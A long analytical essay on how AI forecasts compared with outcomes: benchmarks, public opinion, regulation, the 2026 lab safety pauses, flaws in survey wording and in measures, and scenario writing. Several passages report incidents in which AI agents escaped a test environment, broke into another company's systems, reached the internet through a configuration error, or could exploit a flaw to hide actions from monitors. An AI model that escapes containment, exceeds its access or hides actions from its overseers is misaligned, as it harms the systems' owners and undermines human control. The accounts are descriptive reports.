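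Gloor explained his mistake when another commenter mentioned Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had long expected gradual progress. Gloor had read Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* several times, believed he understood it, and thought its scenario fairly likely. But he had never asked how the world would get from 2021 to the events it describes. If he had, he says, he would probably have noticed that gradual progress leaves no clear moment when somebody builds the first general AI and has to decide whether to lock it up. He had already considered the right future, so a longer list of possibilities would not have helped him. He needed to work through one possibility step by step, which is why he thinks detailed scenarios are promising.

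The ChatGPT case is the weakest. One commenter objected that a calm reaction was also quite possible. ChatGPT might have convinced politicians that AI was helpful and easy to control. Respected academics and business leaders might have refused to say in public that AI could cause human extinction, and the British government might have held a summit on innovation instead of its 2023 summit on AI safety. If the commenter is right, the alarm depended partly on the choices of a fairly small number of people, and a world without it would also have made sense.

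Gloor had already conceded that it would have been unfair to expect anyone to foresee a "ChatGPT moment" ten years earlier, when many people did not expect AI to become so capable well before it transformed the world. He says only that it became foreseeable as a possibility between OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020.

That weaker claim seems right. Attention was easier to predict than its political consequences. According to Sarma and colleagues, ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and a product that so many people try is bound to be widely discussed. It was much less certain whether the discussion would lead to fear, enthusiasm or new laws. A good forecast in 2020 would have given a sizeable probability to a strong public reaction and divided that probability among several kinds. Forecasters who concluded from ChatGPT that the public would become more and more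 worried overcorrected. Respondents to the AI Digest's survey, for example, overestimated public concern for 2025.

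## What laboratories, governments and the public did

Forecasts of how voters, companies and lawmakers would respond to AI have erred in both directions. This only partly fits Gloor and Schubert's suspicion that forecasters tend to leave out how people react, which would usually lead them to expect too little to happen. For 2025, forecasters expected more public concern about AI and more secrecy from AI companies than there was, but they were right that Congress would pass no major AI law. For 2026, they thought it unlikely that any leading company would pause its work for safety reasons, but both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of theirs.

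### Public concern

The polling company Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. Respondents to the AI Digest's survey for 2025 forecast what share would name the advance of computers and technology. According to *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement*, a copy of the question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, the answer would be the average of the last four months of polling in 2025.

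The median forecast was 2%, and the result was about 0.6%. The share had been around 0.4% in late 2024, so respondents expected it to grow roughly fivefold, but it grew by about half. This error was proportionally larger than the one on revenue. Sampling error can hardly explain it, because if Gallup interviews a thousand people a month, 0.6% is about 25 people over four months, while 2% is 80.

Epoch AI suspects that many respondents picked a round number such as 1% or 2% without thinking hard about the exact figure. A few went above 5% because they expected job losses and worries about AI safety to push the subject up the list. Epoch AI's analyst admits that this looks like technologists overrating the importance of their own technology, as economists often accuse them of doing.

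Few Americans named AI as the country's biggest problem, but many were uneasy about it. A survey by the Pew Research Center (2025) found that Americans were much more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and that a majority wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. People with these concerns can still name inflation or immigration as the biggest problem, so a forecaster who relies on polls about worry will overestimate how many people name AI.

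The gap may have narrowed in 2026. In September, a poll for the Associated Press found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast". In one exit poll from the November midterms, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres.

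The respondents who forecast a surge in concern may have been right but a year early. These polls can't show whether this is so, because their questions mention AI and Gallup's does not. The exit poll also combines AI with data centres, which people may oppose because of electricity bills or water use without having a view on AI. Gallup's figure for late 2026 would be a fairer test.

### Why the Cybench forecast was too low

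When respondents made their forecasts, the best score on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, was 35%. They predicted it would reach 62%, and it reached 82%. In log-odds, they expected about half of the improvement that occurred.

Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents had written and found two main reasons for low forecasts on Cybench. Some respondents had pointed to the difficulty of the tasks instead of extending the existing trend. Many expected AI companies to withhold high scores, because a model that does well on Cybench is probably also good at real cyberattacks, and disclosing this invites scrutiny.

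The argument that companies would be reluctant to publish was a thoughtful forecast about institutions. Respondents had asked how companies would react to public attention, as Gloor recommends, but their answer made the forecast worse. They seem to have overlooked that the question depended on the best published score, so one company willing to publish was enough. If five companies each independently had a 50% chance of withholding their results, the chance that all five would do so was only about 3%.

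Epoch AI thinks the same expectation contributed a little to the low forecast for OpenAI's chemical, biological and nuclear rating. It can't have been the main reason, because it applied equally to the cybersecurity and autonomy ratings, where respondents correctly expected a rise. OpenAI was also not very secretive in 2026. In August it announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber danger. Companies may still hide other results, which forecasters would have no way to score.

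### Questions about laws and pledges

Forecasters have done well on resolved questions about regulation, mostly by expecting nothing to happen. In *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether a federal AI law would pass before 2026. The law had to impose binding requirements on AI systems or their development, so an executive order or a general privacy law would not count. The final crowd forecast was 1%, and Congress passed no such law.

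The European Union did regulate the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023), in *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?*, asked Metaculus forecasters whether the Union's main AI law would cover such models. The forecast stood at 99% when the question resolved as yes in July 2024.

Final forecasts make forecasters look good because the answer is often plain by then, so earlier forecasts are more informative. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024) concerned a safety pause in all training runs above a certain size before 2026. Metaculus forecasters gave it 5% in October 2024. Two months later, traders gave 12% on a copy of the question, Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*. By November 2025 the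 Metaculus forecast had fallen to 0.1%. Metaculus forecasters also gave only 0.5% to a joint commitment by labs to constrain what their systems can do, the subject of *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023).

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| EU's AI Act regulates foundation models | 99% chance (final) | Happened, July 2024 |
| Binding US federal AI law before 2026 | 1% chance (final) | Did not happen |
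| Three or more leading laboratories jointly commit to constrain capabilities before 2026 | 0.5% chance (late) | Did not happen |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic pauses all large training runs before 2026 | 5% chance in October 2024 | No such pause is known |
| A major laboratory pauses any research, training or development before 2027 | 10–13% chance in June 2026 | OpenAI announced a pause in August 2026 |

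American states have been more active than Congress in regulating AI, but only after some bargaining. In September 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which required developers to be able to shut their models down and which critics said would create new liability for harm from AI. A year later he signed SB 53, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as lighter and more flexible. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds a similar pattern in other states, where the heaviest bills on leading AI models failed while more moderate ones became law. A forecaster who asked only about SB 1047 would have been right to expect it to fail, but might have missed that regulation was coming anyway.

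Governments can also react against regulation. State of AI's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* reviews a prediction that President Trump would issue an executive order to ban state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. In December 2025, about two months after the prediction, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The Supreme Court part of the prediction is still unresolved. Unlike most forecasts of "more" or "less" regulation, the prediction named a specific institution and the means it would use.

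### The pauses of 2026

In early 2026, a safety pause seemed to be getting less likely. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to stop developing models if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

In early June, traders on Kalshi, an American exchange for bets on events, were betting on whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI would pause AI research for safety reasons before 2027. ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* gives their estimate of the probability as 10%, and Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* gives it as 13%. Kalshi's contract terms cover a safety pause in the development or training of any model, or in any other AI research.

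In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 7 August OpenAI said it would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards. On 18 August it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, although smaller runs continued. The pause appears to satisfy Kalshi's terms, but it would not have satisfied the older Metaculus question about all large training runs.

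One outcome does not prove a 10% forecast wrong. The ClearMarket price was also weak evidence of what informed people thought, because traders had exchanged only about $5,000 on the listing in total, and $4 in the previous day.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the slowdown once the company could not rule out critical cyber abilities. A forecaster who knew this rule could have asked two questions: whether a model would reach that level within the forecast period, and whether OpenAI would then follow the rule. Putting the first at 40% and the second at 70% would have given a 28% chance of a slowdown by this route alone. But a company can rewrite such a rule before it applies, as Anthropic did in February.

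Anthropic paused part of its training after the summer's incidents, as Fortune (2026) reported in September. It also built a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape from a test. The removal of the pledge was therefore a poor guide to what Anthropic would do six months later. No public forecasting question appears to have covered either decision.

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after it announced the slowdown. Later that month, a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI sent teams of agents to attack its research systems and repaired the previously unknown flaws they found.

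OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer model it had planned for October. Forecasters have since begun to allow for such decisions. FutureSearch, for example, cites the withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra as one reason it expects OpenAI's next major advance to come later.

The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump in September. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and mainly about measures such as internal and external safety audits. The closest recorded forecast, Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Meta, or Alphabet CEO pledge AI autonomy limits before 2027?*, concerned a stricter commitment and stood at 10% in July 2026, down from 22% the previous autumn. The page said highly visible incidents could prompt commitments, so forecasters had the right mechanism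 in mind, but an accord about audits would probably not count as a limit on autonomy.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* also describes a law he outlined, which would provide for independent tests and let the government block unsafe models. By then, employees across the industry were giving warnings, and some feared the newest models were already becoming too powerful to control.

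### Why companies moved before Congress

A company can stop a training run in a day, and the incidents of 2026 gave companies a specific reason to do so. People had warned about AI in general terms for years, but an agent that breaks into another company's systems is a security failure with victims, legal risks and faults to repair. The pauses that occurred were mostly for engineering work, such as isolating research systems from the internet, whereas the older forecasting questions were about pauses over dangerous AI in general.

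Forecasters may therefore have judged the companies correctly but underestimated the chance of an incident. A trader in June might have given a serious incident a 15% chance of happening before 2027 and, if it happened, a two-in-three chance of leading to a pause. Her forecast for a pause would have been 10%, the same as Kalshi's price, and most of her error would have come from the 15% estimate. Nobody recorded the two estimates separately, so the surprise about pauses is not clear evidence that people underrate institutions.

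Cost and competition make a long pause difficult. OpenAI says its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimates that monitoring models as they run adds roughly 20% to the computation being monitored. The pauses may have been easier because both companies had similar incidents in the same summer, which made each less likely to lose customers to the other by stopping. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the company's pause a positive sign, but the article notes that how long such efforts last may depend on market pressure.

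Commercial motives can also make a company's promises hard to interpret. According to an analysis from Fudan University, Anthropic reportedly filed for a stock market listing only days before it called on the major laboratories to slow down or pause. Some observers therefore linked its appeal to its valuation. But a six-week delay in training a model is costly whatever the motive, so it is stronger evidence of a response than an appeal for others to slow down.

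Passing a law requires many people to agree on the same text. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reports that members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026. These included a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. In early December, AP found no clear consensus on which ideas could become law. Lawmakers had not even agreed on whether federal rules should override state ones.

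The midterm elections gave Democrats control of the next Congress, but Trump remains president and opposes anything that might hinder the AI industry. If a bill had a 60% chance of passing the House, then a 50% chance of passing the Senate, and then a 40% chance of being signed by the president, its overall chance of becoming law would be 12%. Even if public pressure raises each of these chances, a law may still be unlikely in any given year.

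Traders seem to have understood this. In June 2026, ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* showed a 9% chance of a federal safety bill by the end of the year. A month earlier, Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, which also counts executive orders, showed 26%. Longer deadlines leave more time for a response. In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 35% chance that the United States would require safety checks for AI models by January 2029, according to *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025).

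Even after a law passes, it takes time to have any effect. The European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act until August 2026, two years after the Act became law. Forecasters could have predicted this delay by reading the Act, which specified the date.

### Did the responses slow progress?

The record gives only limited support to the claim that forecasters underrate institutional response. They overestimated public concern and the companies' secrecy, and were right about federal law and joint pledges. The pauses of 2026 are the best evidence for the claim, but they are one cluster of events, and the forecast they contradicted came from a thinly traded market. The record better fits a narrower claim that forecasters may underrate quick decisions by a few people after a visible incident, while judging slower institutions fairly well.

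Such decisions may slow AI progress too little to measure. OpenAI's two pauses, of two weeks and 11 days, lasted 25 days in total. If they had stopped all its progress, and its models' time horizon otherwise doubled every four months, the horizon at the end of the year would be about 13% shorter than without the pauses. A complete stop of six weeks, the length of Anthropic's delay, would make it about 21% shorter. The real effects were probably smaller, because both companies continued other work. METR could hardly detect either difference, since its uncertainty range for a single model can span a factor of ten.

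Monitoring uses computation continuously, but it does not necessarily slow growth. If OpenAI had to monitor everything it ran, it would need about 20% more computation for the same work. When computing capacity doubles every nine months, it grows by 20% in less than two and a half months. After that one delay, progress could continue at its old rate.

There is no clear sign so far that progress has slowed. METR's November estimate, which pointed to faster progress at Anthropic, came after all of the summer's pauses. Progress might have been even faster without the pauses, but nobody can observe that. Some leading researchers doubted that the companies could safely continue at this pace. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to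 slow the AI race*, 2026).

The pauses may still have made AI safer, as intended, because they gave OpenAI time to find and repair flaws in its systems. It is uncertain how much safer they made it. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

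A recurring delay would slow progress more than a single pause. Amodei's outline includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. If a generation of models now takes six months and the whole wait adds to that, each would take eight or nine months, and companies would produce a quarter to a third fewer generations a year. They could reduce the effect by working with older models during the wait. Amodei still calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. For a forecast of AI progress, the chance that Congress adopts such a rule probably matters more than the chance of another two-week pause.

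## Questions and measures that hide what matters

The AI Digest's survey for 2025 asked about five benchmarks, but used a single Gallup figure to measure the public's reaction to AI. Organisers have to settle every question they ask, so they prefer outcomes that anyone can look up on the closing date. A benchmark score is much easier to look up than, say, the effect of AI on trust in politics. A panel can therefore answer all its questions well without considering a development that matters more. The wording of a question and the measure behind it can also cause errors that no forecaster could avoid.

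### Why important questions are hard to ask

Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* describes several difficulties that push organisers towards narrow questions. One is that the most interesting concepts are imprecise. A colleague of his knows of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI". An organiser can leave such a term vague, so that forecasters interpret it slightly differently, or put a lot of effort into defining it.

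Even quantities that sound exact, such as computation per dollar, can be unclear. If a chip maker invests a billion dollars in an AI company that then spends it on the chip maker's products, it is hard to say what the chips really cost. Automation is also hard to define. A restaurant owner who wants to use machines may change the menu to suit them instead of automating the existing kitchen. Portable music players gave people another way to hear music without automating concert halls. Asking what share of existing work machines do would miss both changes.

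Other questions, such as whether AI will permanently disempower humanity, resolve too late to be useful. Organisers can ask about an earlier event instead, but that forecast helps only to the extent that the earlier event predicts the later one. Prizes don't work well for distant questions either. If the question is whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth, a forecaster who wants the prize money should answer no, because the prize would be worth little to her if the answer were yes.

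Sempere also complains that AI questions seldom inform a decision. A Metaculus tournament on AI progress opened with questions about the number of papers on language processing, software's share of American output and the price of graphics chips. Knowing the answers would not clearly change anyone's decisions. He suggests asking whether particular safety research projects will succeed, but admits that these might work less well as forecasting questions.

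Narrow questions are useful because a vague one lets everyone claim afterwards that they were right. A possible compromise, which Sempere takes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is to ask several overlapping questions and combine the answers in an index. An index of public concern could have combined Gallup's figure with polls about worry and a count of proposed laws. It would have shown whether forecasters had misjudged the public or only one odd indicator. But an index costs more to run, and forecasters may find nearly identical questions dull.

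### Every task or every occupation

A carefully defined question can still produce a strange answer. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to perform every task by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116, although the two definitions were very similar. Both definitions excluded work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Both also included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so slow adoption by customers and strict laws should not have affected the answers.

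The dates seem to be in the wrong order. If an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The probability that all occupations are automatable by any year should therefore be at least as high as the probability that all tasks are. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because 1,714 people answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations, and a large gap has appeared in every survey. The figures for 2024 come from Portfolio.

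| Survey | 50% date for every task | 50% date for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The smallest gap in the table, 56 years, is larger than any change from one survey to the next. A reader who wants to know what AI researchers expect will learn more from checking which question they answered than from the latest update.

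Grace and colleagues suggest some possible causes. Respondents may not think of tasks and occupations as closely connected. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after questions on truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after respondents had named an occupation that they thought would be among the last to become automatable. Somebody who has just thought of the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for the automation of all jobs. The organisers could test this by leaving out the earlier questions for a random half of respondents.

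Some respondents may also have misread the question. They were told to think only about feasibility, but Sarma and colleagues write that the estimate for occupations requires economic deployment as well as capability. The researchers made this mistake even with the definition in front of them, so respondents in a hurry could have made it too.

The method of combining the answers may have widened the gap. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The 2116 date was 93 years ahead, so for these respondents it depends on the shape of the fitted curve beyond their last answer. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement. These choices can make a late date even later, but they do not explain why people gave lower probabilities for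 occupations in the first place.

A third estimate from the same survey is much closer to the date for tasks than to the date for occupations. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they joined it. At that rate, the median field would reach human-level performance in 19 years, compared with 24 years for every task and 93 for every occupation. The date for occupations therefore looks like an outlier, though it could still be right.

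The effect of wording varies a lot between questions. Across several wordings of the survey's question about outcomes as bad as human extinction, the share of researchers who gave them at least a 10% chance ranged only from 38% to 51%. But in a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. People who gave it as "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the chance of a lightning strike, had a median answer of 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Most people have little intuition for very small probabilities, so forecasts of rare disasters are probably the most sensitive to changes in wording or answer format.

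### Predicting a vote

In another case, the organisers misdescribed their own question. LEAP's members read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them what percentage of the panel would, at that date, choose each description as the best match for actual progress. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, but the institute's report presented this as a 23% chance that progress would be rapid.

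A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum who writes as titotal objected that predicting a vote is different from giving a probability. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The share she should expect is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%.

The institute planned to score answers by squared error, so her best answer would be 36%. If it used absolute error instead, her best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two shares.

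The same calculation can be used to infer a forecaster's belief from her answer. A forecaster with these views about the panel who answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance, while one who thought the panel would be unanimous and always right would believe it had a 23% chance. The published average is compatible with either belief.

Nobody knows how many people answered the question as written. It was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and did not end with a reminder of what the panel had to estimate. One superforecaster said afterwards that he had misunderstood it. Members of the public, who had less practice with such questions, also answered it.

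The institute corrected both the report and *Introducing LEAP* to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. But it defended the design of the question, arguing that forecasts of a vote can be scored even if people still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. It also said that the mistake had no large effect on the report's five main findings, and titotal accepted that the criticism did not invalidate the rest of the report.

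Both sides have a point, and the institute could satisfy both by asking two questions. titotal proposes asking each expert for her own probability of rapid progress, and then for the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice. The first answer would show what she believes, and the institute could score the second for accuracy. The extra effort seems worthwhile because only a handful of the report's 18 questions concerned AI progress in general, and this was the one readers were most likely to quote.

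Readers also disagreed about how ambitious the slow scenario was. In a comment under titotal's article, one reader argued that even this scenario was very ambitious. It included robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes by the end of 2030, while Metaculus forecasters did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. A member of the LEAP team replied elsewhere that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. Two people who disagree this much about what "slow" means can choose that scenario for opposite reasons.

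### Costa's audit of the evidence

A clear question still needs data to answer it. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones from the computation used to train models. Costa concluded that the public data could not support such a forecast without strong extra assumptions, so he audited the data instead. The audit covers 62 systems and evidence up to 12 August 2026.

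To relate training computation to METR's time horizon, a forecaster needs both figures for the same model. Only seven of the 62 systems had both, because companies that let anyone download their models usually reveal enough to estimate the computation, but all the models METR measured in the sample were closed.

| | Systems in the sample | With an estimate of training computation | With a METR time horizon |
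|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models | 27 | 8 | 26 |
| Downloadable models | 35 | 35 | 0 |

None of the closed models from 2026 in the sample had a public estimate of training computation. Without such estimates, some older definitions are hard to use. For example, Sempere and his colleagues defined a "leading lab" as one that had recently trained a model with at least a hundredth of the computation used in the largest run so far, but nobody can say with confidence which labs qualify if companies keep those figures secret.

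Costa also sorted 71 quantitative results by source. Of these, 62 were benchmark scores and only four came from field experiments, which test what happens when people use AI in their work. METR's time-horizon programme supplied 52 of the 71 (73%). Results from one programme can all be wrong in the same direction, because they share tasks and methods. If METR's tasks are easier for AI than ordinary work, testing more models on them will not reveal the difference.

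The 73% figure warrants caution, however. METR measured 26 of the systems at both 50% and 80% success, which would account for all 52 results. Counting each system once gives 26 results out of 45, or 58%. Costa's study is also a single-author preprint, and he chose many of the systems because they had the records his original forecast required. He says the percentages describe his sample, not the whole literature, which contains many benchmark scores from other groups. The small overlap between computation and time horizons is the more useful finding because it shows what is missing for models that forecasters care about.

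### When the measure changes

If a measure changes between the forecast and the result, auditors may blame the forecaster for the difference. For example, a revision that raises scores makes earlier forecasts look too low.

Changes to METR's tests may affect how fast its time horizon appears to grow. When METR replaced version 1.0 of the tests with version 1.1, it measured some models on both. Costa compared seven of them and found that a doubling on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. Suppose a forecaster correctly expected horizons to double every seven months on the old version, or grow 11-fold in two years. The same progress would appear as about 18-fold growth on the new version, and her forecast would look much too low. With only seven models, the 2.3 estimate is rough, and the true figure could be anywhere from just over 2 to about 2.6. Costa calculates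 that reliably detecting a 10% difference between the versions would take about 31 models.

In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical method, which lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. A forecast of ten hours that would have been exactly right under the old method could then be two hours too high.

FrontierMath's revision in June 2026 probably made old forecasts look too low. Epoch AI dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. If all those errors had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 58% on the old version. The real effect was presumably smaller, because an error in a problem does not always change how answers are marked. LEAP's experts made their forecast before the revision, so the corrections may explain some of their apparent pessimism. Running the same older models on both versions would show how much.

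SWE-Bench Verified scores, by contrast, probably understated models' programming ability. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems that models often failed. At least 59% of those 138, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that wrote correct code every time but failed all 82 would score about 84%. The AI Digest's respondents may therefore have judged the models' programming ability about right, even though their forecast was seven points too high.

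But 84% was not a strict limit, because models had together solved 87% of the problems, which must include some with flawed tests. A possible reason, according to OpenAI's audit, is that leading models had seen some of the problems during training and could have learned the answers the tests expected. Because flawed tests lower a score and leaked answers raise it, it is hard to say how much programming ability a score represents.

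A measure can also become unreliable when models exceed the range it can assess. METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it reported only that the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 50% success was at least 16 hours. That result shows that a forecast of eight hours was too low, but not whether a forecast of 20 hours was more accurate than one of 100. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR published three values in June 2026 and warned that its figures were not robust. In such a case, a question about "METR's time horizon" has no clear answer unless its author has specified in advance which value counts.

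Long-range questions are especially likely to have this problem. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release. LEAP's question about FrontierMath runs until 2030, but the best score had already reached 94% by September 2026. That score can rise by at most six more points, however much AI improves in mathematics.

A measure may disappear before the question closes, as OpenAI's persuasion rating did during the AI Digest's survey. The organisers could have counted this as "no rise", but that would have rewarded forecasters because OpenAI stopped giving the rating. They left the question unscored, which was fairer but meant that the survey provided no evidence about how well forecasters understood AI's ability to persuade people. If companies and researchers drop measures of social effects sooner than measures of technical skill,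 forecast audits will cover social effects even less than the original questions did.

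## Methods for finding what a forecast leaves out

Scoring doesn't penalize a forecaster for a question that nobody asked, so she needs another way to notice what is missing. She can write a story about the future, imagine that her forecast has already failed, ask what would follow from events she had ignored, or argue with someone who disagrees. She can now also have an AI system do this work. There is fairly good evidence that some of these methods produce more ideas, but much less evidence that they produce the right ones.

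### Writing the future in order

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued to 2026, asking at each step what would really happen next. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* in much the same way, then scrapped their first complete version and started over.

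Writing a scenario in chronological order makes it harder to leave out how people react. If companies are selling impressive chatbots at the end of one chapter, the writer has to decide how customers, rivals and newspapers respond in the next. In the 2021 scenario, the hype is "insane" by 2023, people argue over whether the models have common sense, and investors pour money into start-ups. This is close to the excitement about ChatGPT, though the public in the story worries mostly about propaganda and censorship, and hardly at all about losing control of AI.

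The method also led Kokotajlo to ask what chatbots would come to say about themselves. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had not thought about this until he reached that part of the story. He guessed that companies would first train chatbots to deny having feelings, and that customers would find this dull and push the companies towards more interesting answers. He considers the guess partly right.

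Scenarios typically mislead because added detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this error the conjunction fallacy and tested professional forecasters for it in 1982. They asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another group for the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and the same suspension. The second group's average answer was more than three times as high, although the two events together cannot be more probable than the suspension alone.

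The experiment does not show which group's estimate was less accurate. Perhaps mentioning the invasion made an unlikely event seem plausible. But the first group may have failed to think of Poland, in which case its estimate was too low and the extra detail was useful. A writer can keep this benefit by using a story to find one way an outcome could happen, then setting the story aside and estimating the probability that the outcome happens in any way.

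Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team tried to write the most plausible story it could at its chosen level of detail. He thinks specific hypotheses can be valuable even when each one is unlikely.

### How the 2021 scenario held up

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024. Its yearly figures add up to 19 right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. The fully right share fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024, as one would expect when each year's story builds on the last.

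These grades are rough. The grader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and counted statements as vague as "the hype is building". He also had the impression that technical claims did better than social ones, which agrees with Nardo's later review.

Some events in the scenario happened earlier than predicted. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* points out that the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, not 2024, and that AI first beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025. Other predicted events did not happen. New factories did not end the chip shortage in 2024, and the internet did not split into separate territories where rival ideologies each ran their own censorship and propaganda. The story also mentions Kamala Harris's election in passing, an unnecessary detail that gave the forecast another chance to be wrong.

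Kokotajlo's explanations for his misses are useful because they differ. He told Collier that his propaganda forecast had extended a trend from 2021, when many technology companies seemed to lean left and to steer debate through moderation. The companies then did less of this, and some of their leaders supported Trump. He is still unsure how far off he was, since the people who run fake accounts do not publish their results. He had also expected AI companions that play video games with their users, but had not worked out what this would cost, and he says he should have done a little arithmetic about the business. A model has to process an enormous number of images to follow a game, and few customers would pay much extra for that feature.

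Writing a scenario forces the writer to fill every gap, but he can fill one with an assumption he hasn't checked. Even a writer who kept asking what would happen next assumed that one political trend would continue and that one product would be profitable.

### The grades of *AI 2027*

The published grades for *AI 2027* come from its authors' organisation, AI Futures Project. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on measured quantities in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Pace here means the time a change takes in the scenario divided by the time it actually took. For example, the scenario, published in April 2025, has the leading company worth $500 billion by June. OpenAI reached that value by October, so two months of the scenario took about six months, or roughly a third of the predicted pace.

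The scenario's dates can be adjusted by the same 65%. The scenario placed the rise from fully automated programming to superintelligence in 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project also allowed for slower growth in computation and staff, and put the rise between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

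Because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, the project averaged within categories first. Averaging all 15 predictions directly would have given 75%. Research uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up work on AI software, had a pace of only 17%, but this low score has little to do with speed. According to a reply from the *AI 2027* side in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, it was mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began.

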